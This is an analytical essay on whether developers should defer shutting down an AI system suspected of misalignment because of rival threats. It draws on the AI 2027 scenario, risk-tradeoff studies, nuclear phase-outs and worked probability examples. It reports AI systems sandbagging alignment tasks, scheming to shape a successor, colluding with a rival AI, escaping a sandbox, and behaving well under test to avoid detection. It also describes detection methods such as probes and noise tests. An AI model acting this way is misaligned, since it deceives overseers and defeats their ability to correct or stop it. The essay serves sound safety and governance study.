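# Deferring the shutdown of a suspect AI system because of threats from rivals

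## The decision and the argument for deferral

Deferring the shutdown of an AI system means keeping it running, despite evidence that it may be pursuing aims its makers never intended, because switching it off could let a competitor or a hostile state do something worse. The question belongs to AI safety and AI governance, and it arises for companies and governments that have come to depend on a system for important work such as research, programming or defending computer networks. They risk a catastrophe caused by the system if they leave it on, or by an outside party if they turn it off.

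Some of the people who build such systems doubt whether developers can keep them under control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. This definition excludes programs with ordinary bugs and aligned systems that criminals misuse.

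A *suspect system* is one for which there is real but inconclusive evidence of misalignment. The evidence must concern that system in particular, such as test results that look like deliberate underperformance. Pachocki's remark applies to every advanced model, so it does not make any particular one suspect. Because the evidence is inconclusive, the people in charge have to act on a probability of misalignment, and they may disagree widely about how high it is.

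*Shutdown* means ending all use of the system, inside and outside the company. It need not be permanent, since the developer can keep a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Deferral* means deciding to keep a suspect system running for now when the developer could shut it down. This excludes cases where the developer has published the weights or thieves have stolen them, because the developer can then switch off only its own copies.

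An *external threat* is the harm that a competitor, hostile state or other outside party can be expected to cause after a shutdown. Lost revenue and annoyed customers do not count. A rival may overtake a developer that has given up its best tool, or an attacker may get past defences that the system was running.

Whoever can order the shutdown makes the decision. That may be a company's executives or board, a government with authority over the company, or a committee with members from both. The researchers who found the evidence may have no vote.

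### Building, training and releasing

Several other precautions look much like a shutdown from the outside, including postponing the building of a system. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. This was not a shutdown, because the model did not yet exist.

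A pause in training stops a company from making new models or improving the ones it is working on, but it does not by itself take any finished model out of service. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

A company must also decide whether to release a model to the public. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Withholding a model keeps it from customers, but the company's own staff may go on using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, treats internal and external deployment as separate stages, with alignment tests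 and close monitoring for the first and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale for the second. A company could therefore still use a model it judged unfit for release to write the code for that model's successor.

When a developer uses a suspect system for its own research, shutting the system down also slows the training of the next model, even if nobody has decided on a pause. People who argue against a shutdown in that case are often arguing against the slowdown, so it helps to distinguish the two objections.

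### A fictional case: *AI 2027*

The best-known worked example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo and colleagues meant it as a serious guess at how events might go, and they built it month by month by asking what would happen next. Because its companies, AI systems and events are invented, it cannot show how a real committee or AI system would behave, but it gives a concrete case that includes every part of the decision.

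In the story, a leading American company named OpenBrain has built Agent-4 by September 2027, a system better than any human at AI research. Every week, its hundreds of thousands of copies make about a year's worth of progress in algorithms. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. An older, weaker system, Agent-3, checks Agent-4's work.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part was aimed at honesty, but the training process could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. Agent-4 plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's purposes rather than follow OpenBrain's written specification for its systems.

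Agent-3 and the human researchers find signs of this, but none are decisive. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, its performance on some alignment tasks improves. Noise should make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity, loosely comparable to EEG scans of a brain, indicate that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. The company's researchers have also studied deliberately misaligned test models and found that their methods could neither reliably detect this kind of scheming nor train it away.

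Each finding has an innocent explanation. The probes are known to give false alarms, and as far as OpenBrain can tell, every alarm so far could be false. The experiments with test models show that misalignment would be hard to detect, but they do not show that Agent-4 is misaligned. The less worried staff also argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could surely do little harm while Agent-3 watches it inside secure datacentres. In an appendix on the evidence, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that there is "no smoking gun".

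The safety team asks the company to suspend Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have Agent-3 design a new system that is transparent and trustworthy, even if less capable. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and OpenBrain has only a two-month *lead* over its Chinese rival, DeepCent, meaning that DeepCent would need two months to reach OpenBrain's present capability. The leaders worry that a unilateral pause would hand the lead to China, "and with it, control over the future".

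A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, which would be a full shutdown. They argue that the whole project now depends on a system that may be working against it. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. The chief executive, feigning neutrality, proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

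The committee votes 6–4 to continue. The extra training consists of quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear without removing their cause. Agent-4 continues as before, but more carefully, and builds Agent-5 to its own design. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust and with it control over more and more of the economy and the armed forces. China's leading AI, also misaligned, makes a deal with Agent-5. In 2030 the AI system that the two designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

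In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory its copies use to communicate, forcing them to write to one another in English that people and weaker models can read. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question frozen earlier versions of Agent-4 in isolation. The versions contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. The leaders accept this as evidence and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. The US government compensates by merging the other American companies' computing resources into OpenBrain, which slowly pulls ahead again. A small committee of humans keeps control of the future.

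Under the definitions above, both endings begin with deferral. The committee that "slows down" also keeps the suspect system running for weeks, under restrictions that it uses to find out whether the suspicion is right. According to a footnote, OpenBrain even enlists Agent-4's help in training Safer-1, because unassisted people can no longer keep up with the research. The two votes therefore differ less over whether to shut the system down that day than over how the company uses the time and whether it is prepared to lose its lead.

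The narrator tells readers that Agent-4 is misaligned, but the committee does not know this, so the disaster in the first ending does not prove that the vote was unreasonable on the evidence the members had. Kokotajlo and colleagues also do not offer the second ending as a plan. They think slowing down was the better choice at the vote, but they do not endorse many of the decisions made in either branch.

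The two-month gap is invented, but its order of magnitude is plausible. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race.

### The argument in five premises

Some of the OpenBrain executives' reasoning closely resembles arguments made outside fiction. In an essay on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in developing and deploying AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also argues for slowing down, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that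 safe AI was impossible. Both texts concern AI development in general. Neither is a defence of keeping a suspect system running, and reaching that conclusion from their starting point would take several further steps.

Written out in full, the argument for deferral has five premises:

1. If the developer shuts the system down, a rival will gain a dangerous advantage.
2. That outcome would be very bad.
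3. Keeping the system running makes the outcome materially less likely.
4. The system risk that the developer accepts in return is smaller than the rival risk it avoids.
5. No other available option does better.

If all five premises hold, the developer should keep the system running for now. This conclusion is provisional because leads shrink and evidence accumulates, so a true premise may become false within months.

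Without the external threat in premise 1, a shutdown might be expensive, but the developer would have no outside danger to weigh against the danger from the system. The premise is a prediction about how a rival would use the opening a shutdown created, and it depends on what the developer has left. Without Agent-4, OpenBrain would still have Agent-3, so DeepCent's opening would be the difference in capability between the two systems, and it would last until OpenBrain built a replacement.

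The argument needs premise 2 because falling behind is not always a disaster. If DeepCent's success meant only that OpenBrain lost customers, nobody could reasonably risk a catastrophe to prevent it. Anthropic and Amodei argue most directly for this premise, which includes both a forecast and a value judgement about how bad it would be for an authoritarian government to hold the most powerful AI, compared with the other things that could go wrong.

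Premise 1 can be true while premise 3 is false, though the two are easy to confuse. Premise 1 describes what happens after a shutdown, while premise 3 compares that with what happens if the system stays on. A rival may gain the advantage in both cases, for example by stealing the developer's models, as China does earlier in *AI 2027*. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe caused by DeepCent is 20% if OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and 19% if it does not. DeepCent is then a grave danger, and premises 1 and 2 may well be true, but deferring the shutdown lowers the chance of that catastrophe by only one percentage point.

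Premise 4 accounts for the danger of deferral itself. *System risk* is the probability that keeping the suspect system running leads to catastrophe. *Rival risk* is the probability of a catastrophe caused by an outside party, and it can differ according to whether the system stays on. In risk analysis, system risk is the target risk of a shutdown, meaning the risk it is intended to reduce, and any rise in rival risk is a countervailing risk that the shutdown creates. The first three premises don't address system risk, so alone they would justify running a system that was almost certain to turn on its operators, provided that it also held back a rival. The part of rival risk that deferral removes has to exceed system risk, and in the example just given that part is one percentage point, not the full twenty. In the debate that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, nobody puts a figure on either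 quantity. The executives call the evidence inconclusive, which could describe a 5% chance of misalignment or a 60% chance.

The argument needs premise 5 because even if running the system is better than shutting it down, the developer might have a better option than either. OpenBrain's committee hears about a return to Agent-3, sabotage, a treaty and the chief executive's compromise, which is itself a form of deferral with extra precautions. The debate as told does not mention cutting the copies off from one another and questioning them separately. OpenBrain tries this first in the other ending, and it produces the evidence that the committee lacked.

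## Risk-risk tradeoffs and where they mislead

The fourth premise involves weighing one danger against another. Scholars of health, safety and environmental regulation have studied such tradeoffs since the early 1980s, under the names *risk-risk analysis* and *risk tradeoff analysis*. The standard work is *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a collection edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener. They argue that a policy against one risk (the target risk) may create others (countervailing risks) that offset some or all of its benefit, so regulators should examine both kinds before they act.

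The usual model for risk-risk tradeoffs is medicine, where a treatment for one illness can cause another. The legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz also give examples from regulation in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002). White asbestos does little harm while it stays in a school's walls, but removing it sends fibres into the air and endangers the workers, so removal is probably more dangerous than doing nothing.

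Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs into four types, according to whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| Type | Harm | People harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | A ban on cyclamates, sweeteners suspected of causing cancer, sent consumers to saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer as well |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Less chlorine in drinking water lowers a cancer risk but leaves the people who drink it more exposed to microbes |
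| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Recycling lead batteries moves the danger of lead poisoning to workers and residents near the smelter |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Stricter fuel-economy rules reduce pollution but push some buyers into smaller, less safe cars |

### Which type a shutdown is

The type of tradeoff depends on what the rival would do with its advantage. If the rival's AI would also escape human control, shutdown trades one risk for another of the same kind to the same people, since a runaway system threatens everybody wherever it was built. This is a risk offset. Because both dangers end in the same outcome, the developer can compare their probabilities without deciding which outcome is worse.

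However, an offset is an awkward reason to defer shutdown. If both systems are likely to escape control, keeping the lead mainly determines whose system escapes first. The developer needs another reason to continue, such as grounds for thinking its own system is safer or a plan to use the lead to make it safer. The evidence against its system may also count against the rival's. If a company's training methods can't distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty, a rival using similar methods probably has the same problem.

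Now suppose the rival would keep control of its AI and use it to dominate other countries. The harms now differ but still threaten more or less everyone, so this is a risk substitution. Besides estimating probabilities, somebody now has to judge how bad domination by an authoritarian government would be compared with human extinction or a permanent loss of control to machines. Two committee members who agree on every probability could therefore vote differently. A member who thinks that even a very bad regime might one day fall will accept a larger chance of domination to avoid a small chance of extinction or permanent loss of control.

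In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders worry that China will gain control over the future, which would be a substitution. But China's leading AI turns out to be misaligned as well, so the tradeoff they faced was closer to an offset. They didn't know that, but nobody in the debate as told asks which of the two it was, even though the answer would have changed how much the two-month lead mattered.

Transfers and transformations are more likely when the harms are smaller or more local. For example, a government might keep a suspect system running because the system protects the country's hospitals from cyberattack. Shutting it down would endanger patients in that country, while leaving it on may endanger people in many other countries. Those people bear part of the system risk, get little of the protection, and have no vote.

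Rascoff and Revesz sort tradeoffs in another way, by how directly the precaution causes the new harm. Taking chlorine out of water directly exposes people to microbes. In the fuel-economy example, the harm takes more steps. The rule raises the price of large cars, some buyers choose small ones or keep old ones, and some of those buyers crash. An AI shutdown can cause harm in either way. Switching off a system that is blocking attacks removes that protection immediately. Switching off a system that does research harms people only if the rival notices or happens to be close behind, uses the time well, reaches a dangerous capability, and then misuses it or loses control of it. Even if each of these steps is likely, the whole sequence may be unlikely.

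### A countervailing risk may be small

A regulator that identifies a countervailing risk still has to measure it, and sometimes the risk is trivial. In the late 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tightened its limits on ground-level ozone, which damages breathing. Ozone also blocks some ultraviolet light, and opponents of the new limits argued that reducing it would cause more cataracts and skin cancer. According to Rascoff and Revesz, the EPA claimed that the law barred it from considering any benefit of a pollutant. A federal appeals court called this reading "bizarre" and ordered the agency to consider ozone's whole effect on health. In 2001 the EPA proposed to keep its standards because it judged the extra harm negligible compared with the benefits. Some economists thought the agency had given the evidence too little weight, but by then the dispute was about how large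 the harm was.

The same article describes a worse error. In 1992 the White House budget office suspended its review of a proposal to limit more than 600 contaminants in workplace air. It reasoned that the rules might harm the workers they were supposed to protect, because some firms would close or move overseas, workers would lose income, and poorer people are less healthy. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics". The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that the budget office had used the argument to get around a legal ban on weighing costs against benefits, and had also applied the method incorrectly. The budget office backed down.

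There is some truth in the idea that poverty damages health, and every expensive rule makes somebody poorer, so an official who is allowed to argue from expense to poverty to ill health can find a countervailing risk in any rule that costs money. Similarly, nearly anything that delays a leading AI developer or costs it money helps its competitors a little, and a person who wants to avoid the delay or expense can describe that help as a danger to the world. The description may be accurate, but supporting it requires an estimate of how much help the rival gets and how much more likely that makes a catastrophe.

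This history made many people suspicious of the method. Esty begins *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, by remarking that risk had become "a four-letter word" among environmentalists, who saw risk analysis as a brake on regulation. Yet an early argument for paying attention to these tradeoffs was modest. Whipple warned in *Redistributing Risk* (1985) that banning one hazard often introduces another, but granted that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk.

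### The side benefits of precaution

Rascoff and Revesz's main complaint is that risk tradeoff analysis includes the incidental harms of a precaution but leaves out its incidental benefits, so it makes precaution look worse than it is. The article lists many such benefits. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, introduced to reduce air pollution, also cut deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. Artificial wetlands built to clean wastewater became wildlife habitats and reduced flooding. Aspirin began as a painkiller and fever treatment, and doctors now also prescribe it to prevent heart attacks.

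In 1995, Graham and Wiener considered the possibility that a policy aimed at one risk might also reduce others. They called these benefits "coincident risk reductions" and thought they would be less common than countervailing risks, for three connected reasons. First, an organised group that wants to be rid of a risk will often push it onto people who have no voice in the decision, and the official in charge has little incentive to protect them. Second, no comparable force produces accidental benefits. Third, an official who did foresee a benefit to outsiders would either ask them for political support in return or trim the policy to remove the benefit.

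Rascoff and Revesz dispute each step. Several groups usually compete for an official's attention, so fewer people go unheard than the theory assumes. A group that wants a policy has good reason to look for versions that also help others, because those others become allies. Officials often can't trim the incidental benefits. A rule that makes power stations emit less sulphur dioxide may also reduce their greenhouse gases, and no official can keep the first effect while removing the second. It is also unclear why an official would work to ensure that nobody benefits by accident.

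I find the strongest part of the rebuttal to be about scope.

Graham and Wiener's defence of leaving out side benefits concerns risks that move from one group of people to another, so it can apply only to risk transfers and transformations. It gives no reason to leave out side benefits when a shutdown is a risk offset or substitution, with everyone exposed either way.

Shutting down a suspect AI system gives researchers time to investigate it. While the system runs, it may produce work faster than anyone can check it, as Agent-4 does in the scenario "AI 2027". Once it stops, the backlog stops growing, and researchers can examine its past work, its messages and its stored weights. They may find proof of misalignment, or they may find that the alarm was false, in which case the developer can switch the system back on with more reason to trust it.

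A shutdown also sends a signal to rivals. A company can announce its concern about safety without giving anything up, so shutting down its best tool is more credible evidence of that concern. Worried staff at a rival company could cite the shutdown as a precedent. If the rival slowed down as a result, the shutdown would have lowered the countervailing risk that people feared it would raise, but the rival might instead speed up. The developer also learns which jobs its people and older systems can do without the suspect one, which should make the next shutdown easier.

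Nobody has measured any of these benefits, and a developer shouldn't assume they are large. But forecasts of how a rival would exploit a shutdown are guesses of similar quality, so it would be odd to demand proof of the benefits and accept the forecasts without it. The benefits also tend to be noticed later than the harms. Rascoff and Revesz describe how thalidomide left the market in 1961 because it caused birth defects, and American regulators approved it only in 1998, for a complication of leprosy. When a company shuts down a system, the teams that lose it will complain on the first day, but researchers may need months to learn anything from the shutdown.

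### Closing nuclear plants after Fukushima

The nuclear shutdowns that followed the Fukushima accident of March 2011 are among the best-measured cases of a precaution with deadly side effects. Germany had seventeen working reactors. Its government took eight older ones offline soon after the accident, closed them permanently that year, and closed two more by 2017. Nothing had changed at the German plants, but the public had become more afraid of them and held large protests.

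*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, a working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), estimates the effects of the closures with a machine-learning model trained on hourly records from 2010 to 2017, including demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of individual plants. The model predicts how much each plant would have produced in each hour with and without the phase-out, and the paper treats the difference as the policy's effect.

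Nuclear output was lower by about 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38%. Hard coal replaced the largest share, producing 28.5 terawatt-hours more than it otherwise would have, and imports and gas supplied much of the rest. Using each plant's emission rates and existing estimates of health damage, Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. They valued each life at $7.9 million, so deaths accounted for $8.7 billion of the total cost of about $12 billion a year.

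These figures are less certain than they look. A second calculation in the same paper used pollution monitors near the plants and counted only people living within 20 kilometres. It put the mortality cost at $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths at the same value per life. The later journal article, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), puts the total cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from mortality. It still concludes that the phase-out would look worthwhile only to a government that greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident was.

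The working paper cites estimates that Fukushima will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion over forty years. If the German closures cost $12 billion a year, they would pay for themselves only by preventing an accident of that size roughly once every 28 to 63 years, leaving aside nuclear waste. The journal article puts the cost of the closures lower, so they could pay for themselves by preventing accidents less often.

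In Japan, the deaths came from higher electricity prices. All the country's nuclear power stations stopped after the Fukushima accident, and the fossil fuels that replaced them made electricity more expensive. People used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. The journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), also finds that the shutdown increased mortality by raising prices.

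The comparison with the accident doesn't settle whether Japan was right to close its plants, because the accident had already happened and closing them couldn't undo it. The shutdown should be compared with the accidents that the remaining plants might have had if they had kept running, which are much harder to count. People make the same mistake about AI if they compare the harm from a shutdown with the damage a suspect system has done so far, which may be nothing.

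Both countries had good reason to ask what would replace the thing they were switching off, and so does an AI developer. Germany's replacement was mostly coal, even though it was building renewable power quickly. The replacement for a suspect AI system could be an older model, human staff, or a rival's system used by somebody else, and these differ greatly.

The German case also shows that people can give more weight to the more visible danger, regardless of its size. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) suggests that a nuclear accident is vivid, especially to people who remember Chernobyl, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station. In an argument about AI, the same tendency may favor keeping the system running. Some people will find a rival with a name, a flag and a published list of products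 easier to fear than misalignment, for which the evidence may be a strange pattern in a test.

Unlike a suspect AI system, a reactor has no aims of its own. It may be dangerous, but it doesn't behave better during inspections to avoid being shut down, and it doesn't help design the next reactor. Its danger in a given year doesn't depend on whether anyone suspects it. Coal plants, which also have no aims, filled the gap because the market needed their electricity, whereas a rival can watch for a shutdown and plan around it. The German estimates also rest on thousands of hours of operation and long medical experience with air pollution. Developers have no such record of AI shutdowns, so their estimates should have much wider ranges than the German ones.

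### The Patriot in Iraq

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, is closer to the AI case because its software helps decide what to shoot at and its operators had reason to doubt it while an enemy was attacking. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The US Army kept its Patriots in use because Iraq was still firing ballistic missiles. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

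Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, describes both incidents in his book *Army of None* (2018). In the first, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly, and the crew had only seconds to decide. In the second, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, which was enough for the system to fire because it was in automatic mode.

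The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The board also found serious faults. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft worked poorly, the batteries lacked a good shared picture of the sky, and the system was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust its software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights.

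The Patriot engaged nine missiles and killed three friendly airmen. That may have been worth it, but nobody knows how many people those missiles would have killed, and the totals compare the Patriot as it was with no Patriot at all, leaving out other options. Requiring a person to approve every shot would have protected friendly aircraft but somewhat slowed the response to missiles, which is an ordinary tradeoff. Better identification of friendly aircraft would have made fratricide less likely without letting more missiles through.

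An option that lowers both the target risk and the countervailing risk is a *risk-superior move*. Hofstetter, Bare and colleagues (2002) argue that a comprehensive analysis of the alternatives helps decision-makers prioritize these moves. Framing a decision as a tradeoff between two dangers can hide them, because people tend to argue about which danger is bigger and may stop looking for a way to reduce both. A risk-superior move still requires resources, usually money or time, and in the middle of a war there may be no time to build one.

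The Patriot is more like a suspect AI system than the reactors are. People depended on it, the outside threat was real, and the first shootdown was evidence of a fault but didn't show how far the fault extended. But investigators could study what had gone wrong, because they had records, surviving crews and a machine that would not change its behaviour to mislead them. Each failure destroyed one aircraft, and the army could learn from it. A misaligned AI system might behave well whenever it was tested, and its first unmistakable failure might be too large to correct.

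Even with these advantages, the first shootdown did not prevent the second. The software mistook the Tornado for one kind of missile, and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false track of another kind, so correcting the first error would not have corrected the second. A developer that repairs the one fault it has found in a suspect AI system may likewise leave others in place, and the system may be hiding them.

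## Comparing the risk of continuing with the risk of stopping

The fourth premise of the argument for deferral weighs system risk against the part of rival risk that deferral removes. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder who later joined Anthropic, wrote several posts in 2022 about a wider version of this choice, which he called the AI deployment problem. One of them, *Racing through a minefield*, compares AI developers to people racing each other across mined ground, where anyone who moves too fast may set off a catastrophe. He used *action risk* for the danger of going ahead with a powerful system, and *inaction risk* for the danger of holding back while somebody less careful goes ahead.

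Karnofsky describes a developer deciding whether to build or deploy a system. When the system is already running, the terms "action risk" and "inaction risk" can mislead, because the developer takes the action risk by doing nothing. If a committee cannot agree or asks for another meeting, the system keeps running.

A numerical comparison needs four estimates: the probability that the system is misaligned, the probability that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe if it stays on, and the risk from rivals with and without the system. All four must cover the same period, such as the year the developer expects to need for a trustworthy replacement. The figures below illustrate how the estimates fit together, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

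### From a warning sign to a probability

Suppose that, before any warning sign, the developer's researchers would have put the chance of misalignment at 5%. They then get a test result that a misaligned system is ten times as likely to produce as an aligned one. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, they multiply those odds by ten to get 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34.5%.

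The same calculation is easier to follow with counts. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 similar systems are misaligned and the other 1,900 are aligned. If the test flags half of the misaligned systems and one in twenty of the aligned ones, it flags 50 misaligned systems and 95 aligned ones. A flagged system therefore has a 50 in 145 chance of being misaligned. Most flagged systems are aligned, although people who hear that a misaligned system is "ten times more likely" to be flagged may think the case is nearly proved.

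The prior probability of misalignment matters as much as the test. The same result raises a prior of 1% to about 9%, and a prior of 20% to about 71%. The strength of the evidence also depends on how often aligned systems produce it. If a probe like those in "AI 2027" goes off for 90% of misaligned systems and 60% of aligned ones, an alarm raises a 5% probability of misalignment only to about 7%.

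If a system has a 5% chance of being misaligned, two independent warning signs, each ten times as likely to appear in a misaligned system as in an aligned one, would raise that chance to 84%. But the signs may share an innocent cause, such as an odd feature of the training data, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would then count the same evidence twice.

The developer also has to weigh good results. Suppose it runs a further test that 95% of aligned systems pass. If only 20% of misaligned systems could pass, a pass would lower the probability that the system is misaligned from 34.5% to about 10%. If 90% of misaligned systems could pass by behaving well during the test, a pass would lower it only to about 33%. OpenBrain's quick fixes produce passes of this second kind, which are almost no evidence of alignment.

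### What the system's protection is worth

If the risk from rivals is 30% when the developer shuts the system down and 20% when the system keeps running, only the 10-percentage-point difference counts in favour of deferring the shutdown.

The break-even point is a little above ten points, because the rival cannot cause a catastrophe in a world where the system has already caused one. Write *s* for system risk, and assume for now that the two catastrophes are equally bad. The total risk of continuing is then *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.20. This is below the 30% risk of shutting down only if

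*s* < (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 12.5%.

To find *s*, the developer has to estimate how often a misaligned system would cause a catastrophe. It might lack the ability or the opportunity, or the staff might stop it in time. Suppose it would cause one 30% of the time (an estimate separate from the 30% rival risk). System risk is then 0.345 × 0.30, or about 10%, which is under the threshold. The total risk is 28.3% for continuing and 30% for a shutdown, so continuing looks better.

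### Relying on a misaligned system for protection

That calculation is wrong because it assumes that the system holds back the rival equally well whether or not it is misaligned. The developer wants the system for work such as research or network defence, but a misaligned system might do this work badly on purpose, as Agent-4 does with some alignment tasks in "AI 2027", or leave a weakness in the network for its own later use. The developer can't rely on it for protection, so rival risk should go back to 30% in the cases where the system is misaligned.

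| If the system keeps running | Chance of this case | Chance of catastrophe in this case | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is aligned and protects the developer | 65.5% | 20% | 13.1% |
| It is misaligned and causes a catastrophe | 10.3% | 100% | 10.3% |
| It is misaligned, causes no catastrophe itself and gives no protection | 24.1% | 30% | 7.2% |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 30.7%:

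0.345 × 0.3 + 0.345 × 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.655 × 0.20 = 0.307.

Shutting down now looks slightly better, although none of the four estimates has changed.

Running the system lowers total risk by 10 percentage points (from 30% to 20%) if it is aligned and raises it by 21 points (from 30% to 51%) if it is misaligned. Continuing is therefore better only if the probability of misalignment is below 10/31, or about 32%. The wrong version gave a limit of about 42%.

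A misaligned system could have its own reasons to fight the rival. Agent-4 needs OpenBrain to stay ahead because its plans would fail if DeepCent's AI took over first, so it might defend the company's network very well. If a misaligned system provided more than about 29% of the protection that an aligned one would, continuing would again be the better choice in the example. But such a system protects the developer only while their interests coincide. In the scenario's first ending, Agent-4's successor makes a deal with the Chinese AI.

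A shutdown may also leave some of the system risk in place, because the suspect system may already have put hidden flaws into the company's code or influenced the training of the next model. As with rival risk, only the removable part should count in the comparison. If a misaligned system had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe even after a shutdown, through damage it had already done, the total risk of shutting down would be 31.0%, slightly more than the 30.7% for continuing.

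The two options are so close in this example that no sensible committee would decide by the difference. The arithmetic is more useful for finding which estimates matter. Each row of the table below changes one estimate and keeps the others the same, assuming that misaligned systems give no protection and that a shutdown removes all system risk.

| Change to the example | Total risk if the system runs | Total risk after a shutdown |
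|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 30% |
| The prior is 3% | 27.3% | 30% |
| The evidence is twenty times likelier from a misaligned system | 35.9% | 30% |
| A misaligned system causes catastrophe 10% of the time | 25.9% | 30% |
| A misaligned system causes catastrophe 60% of the time | 37.9% | 30% |
| An aligned system lowers rival risk only to 25% | 34.0% | 30% |
| An aligned system lowers rival risk to 10% | 24.1% | 30% |

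Two people could accept the same method and test result and still disagree by ten points or more, but they would at least know whether they disagreed about the system's motives, its abilities or the rival.

### When the outcomes are not equally bad

In the example so far, a catastrophe caused by the rival counts as equally bad as an AI takeover. That assumption is suitable for a risk offset, but in a substitution, where the rival keeps control of its AI, the two outcomes need separate weights.

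Suppose a committee rates the rival's victory half as bad as a takeover. Each point of rival risk then counts for half a point. In the simple version, where the system protects the developer either way, the highest acceptable system risk falls from 12.5% to

(0.15 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = about 5.6%.

In the corrected version, a system risk of 10% is far too high to justify continuing. The expected loss is 20.5 points for continuing and 15 for shutting down, so the result is no longer close.

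The danger from a rival may also combine runaway AI and domination. If each made up half of it, the average weight would be three quarters and the threshold about 8.8%. For someone who thinks domination is as bad as extinction, the threshold stays at 12.5%.

### Flaws that both sides share

The example has also treated the two dangers as unrelated, although similar training methods may have given both sides' systems the same flaw.

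Suppose that rival risk after a shutdown is 45% if the developer's own system is misaligned and 22% if it is aligned. The average is still about 30%. If the system is misaligned, shutting it down now lowers total risk by only 16.5 points rather than 21, because the rival's AI may well cause the catastrophe anyway. If the system is aligned, the rival's probably is too, so there is less danger to prevent. If the developer's system still removes a third of rival risk, continuing to run it lowers total risk by 7.3 points rather than 10. Because both benefits shrink by similar proportions, the break-even probability of misalignment falls only slightly, from 32% to 31%.

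The larger effect is on the developer's next model. A company that keeps its lead will train another model, and if its methods are flawed, that model may be misaligned even if the present one is aligned. The 20% figure for rival risk does not include this risk. If the flaw adds five percentage points to the danger that remains when the present system is aligned and running, the total risk of continuing rises from 30.7% to 34.0%.

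### Accepting the same risk every month

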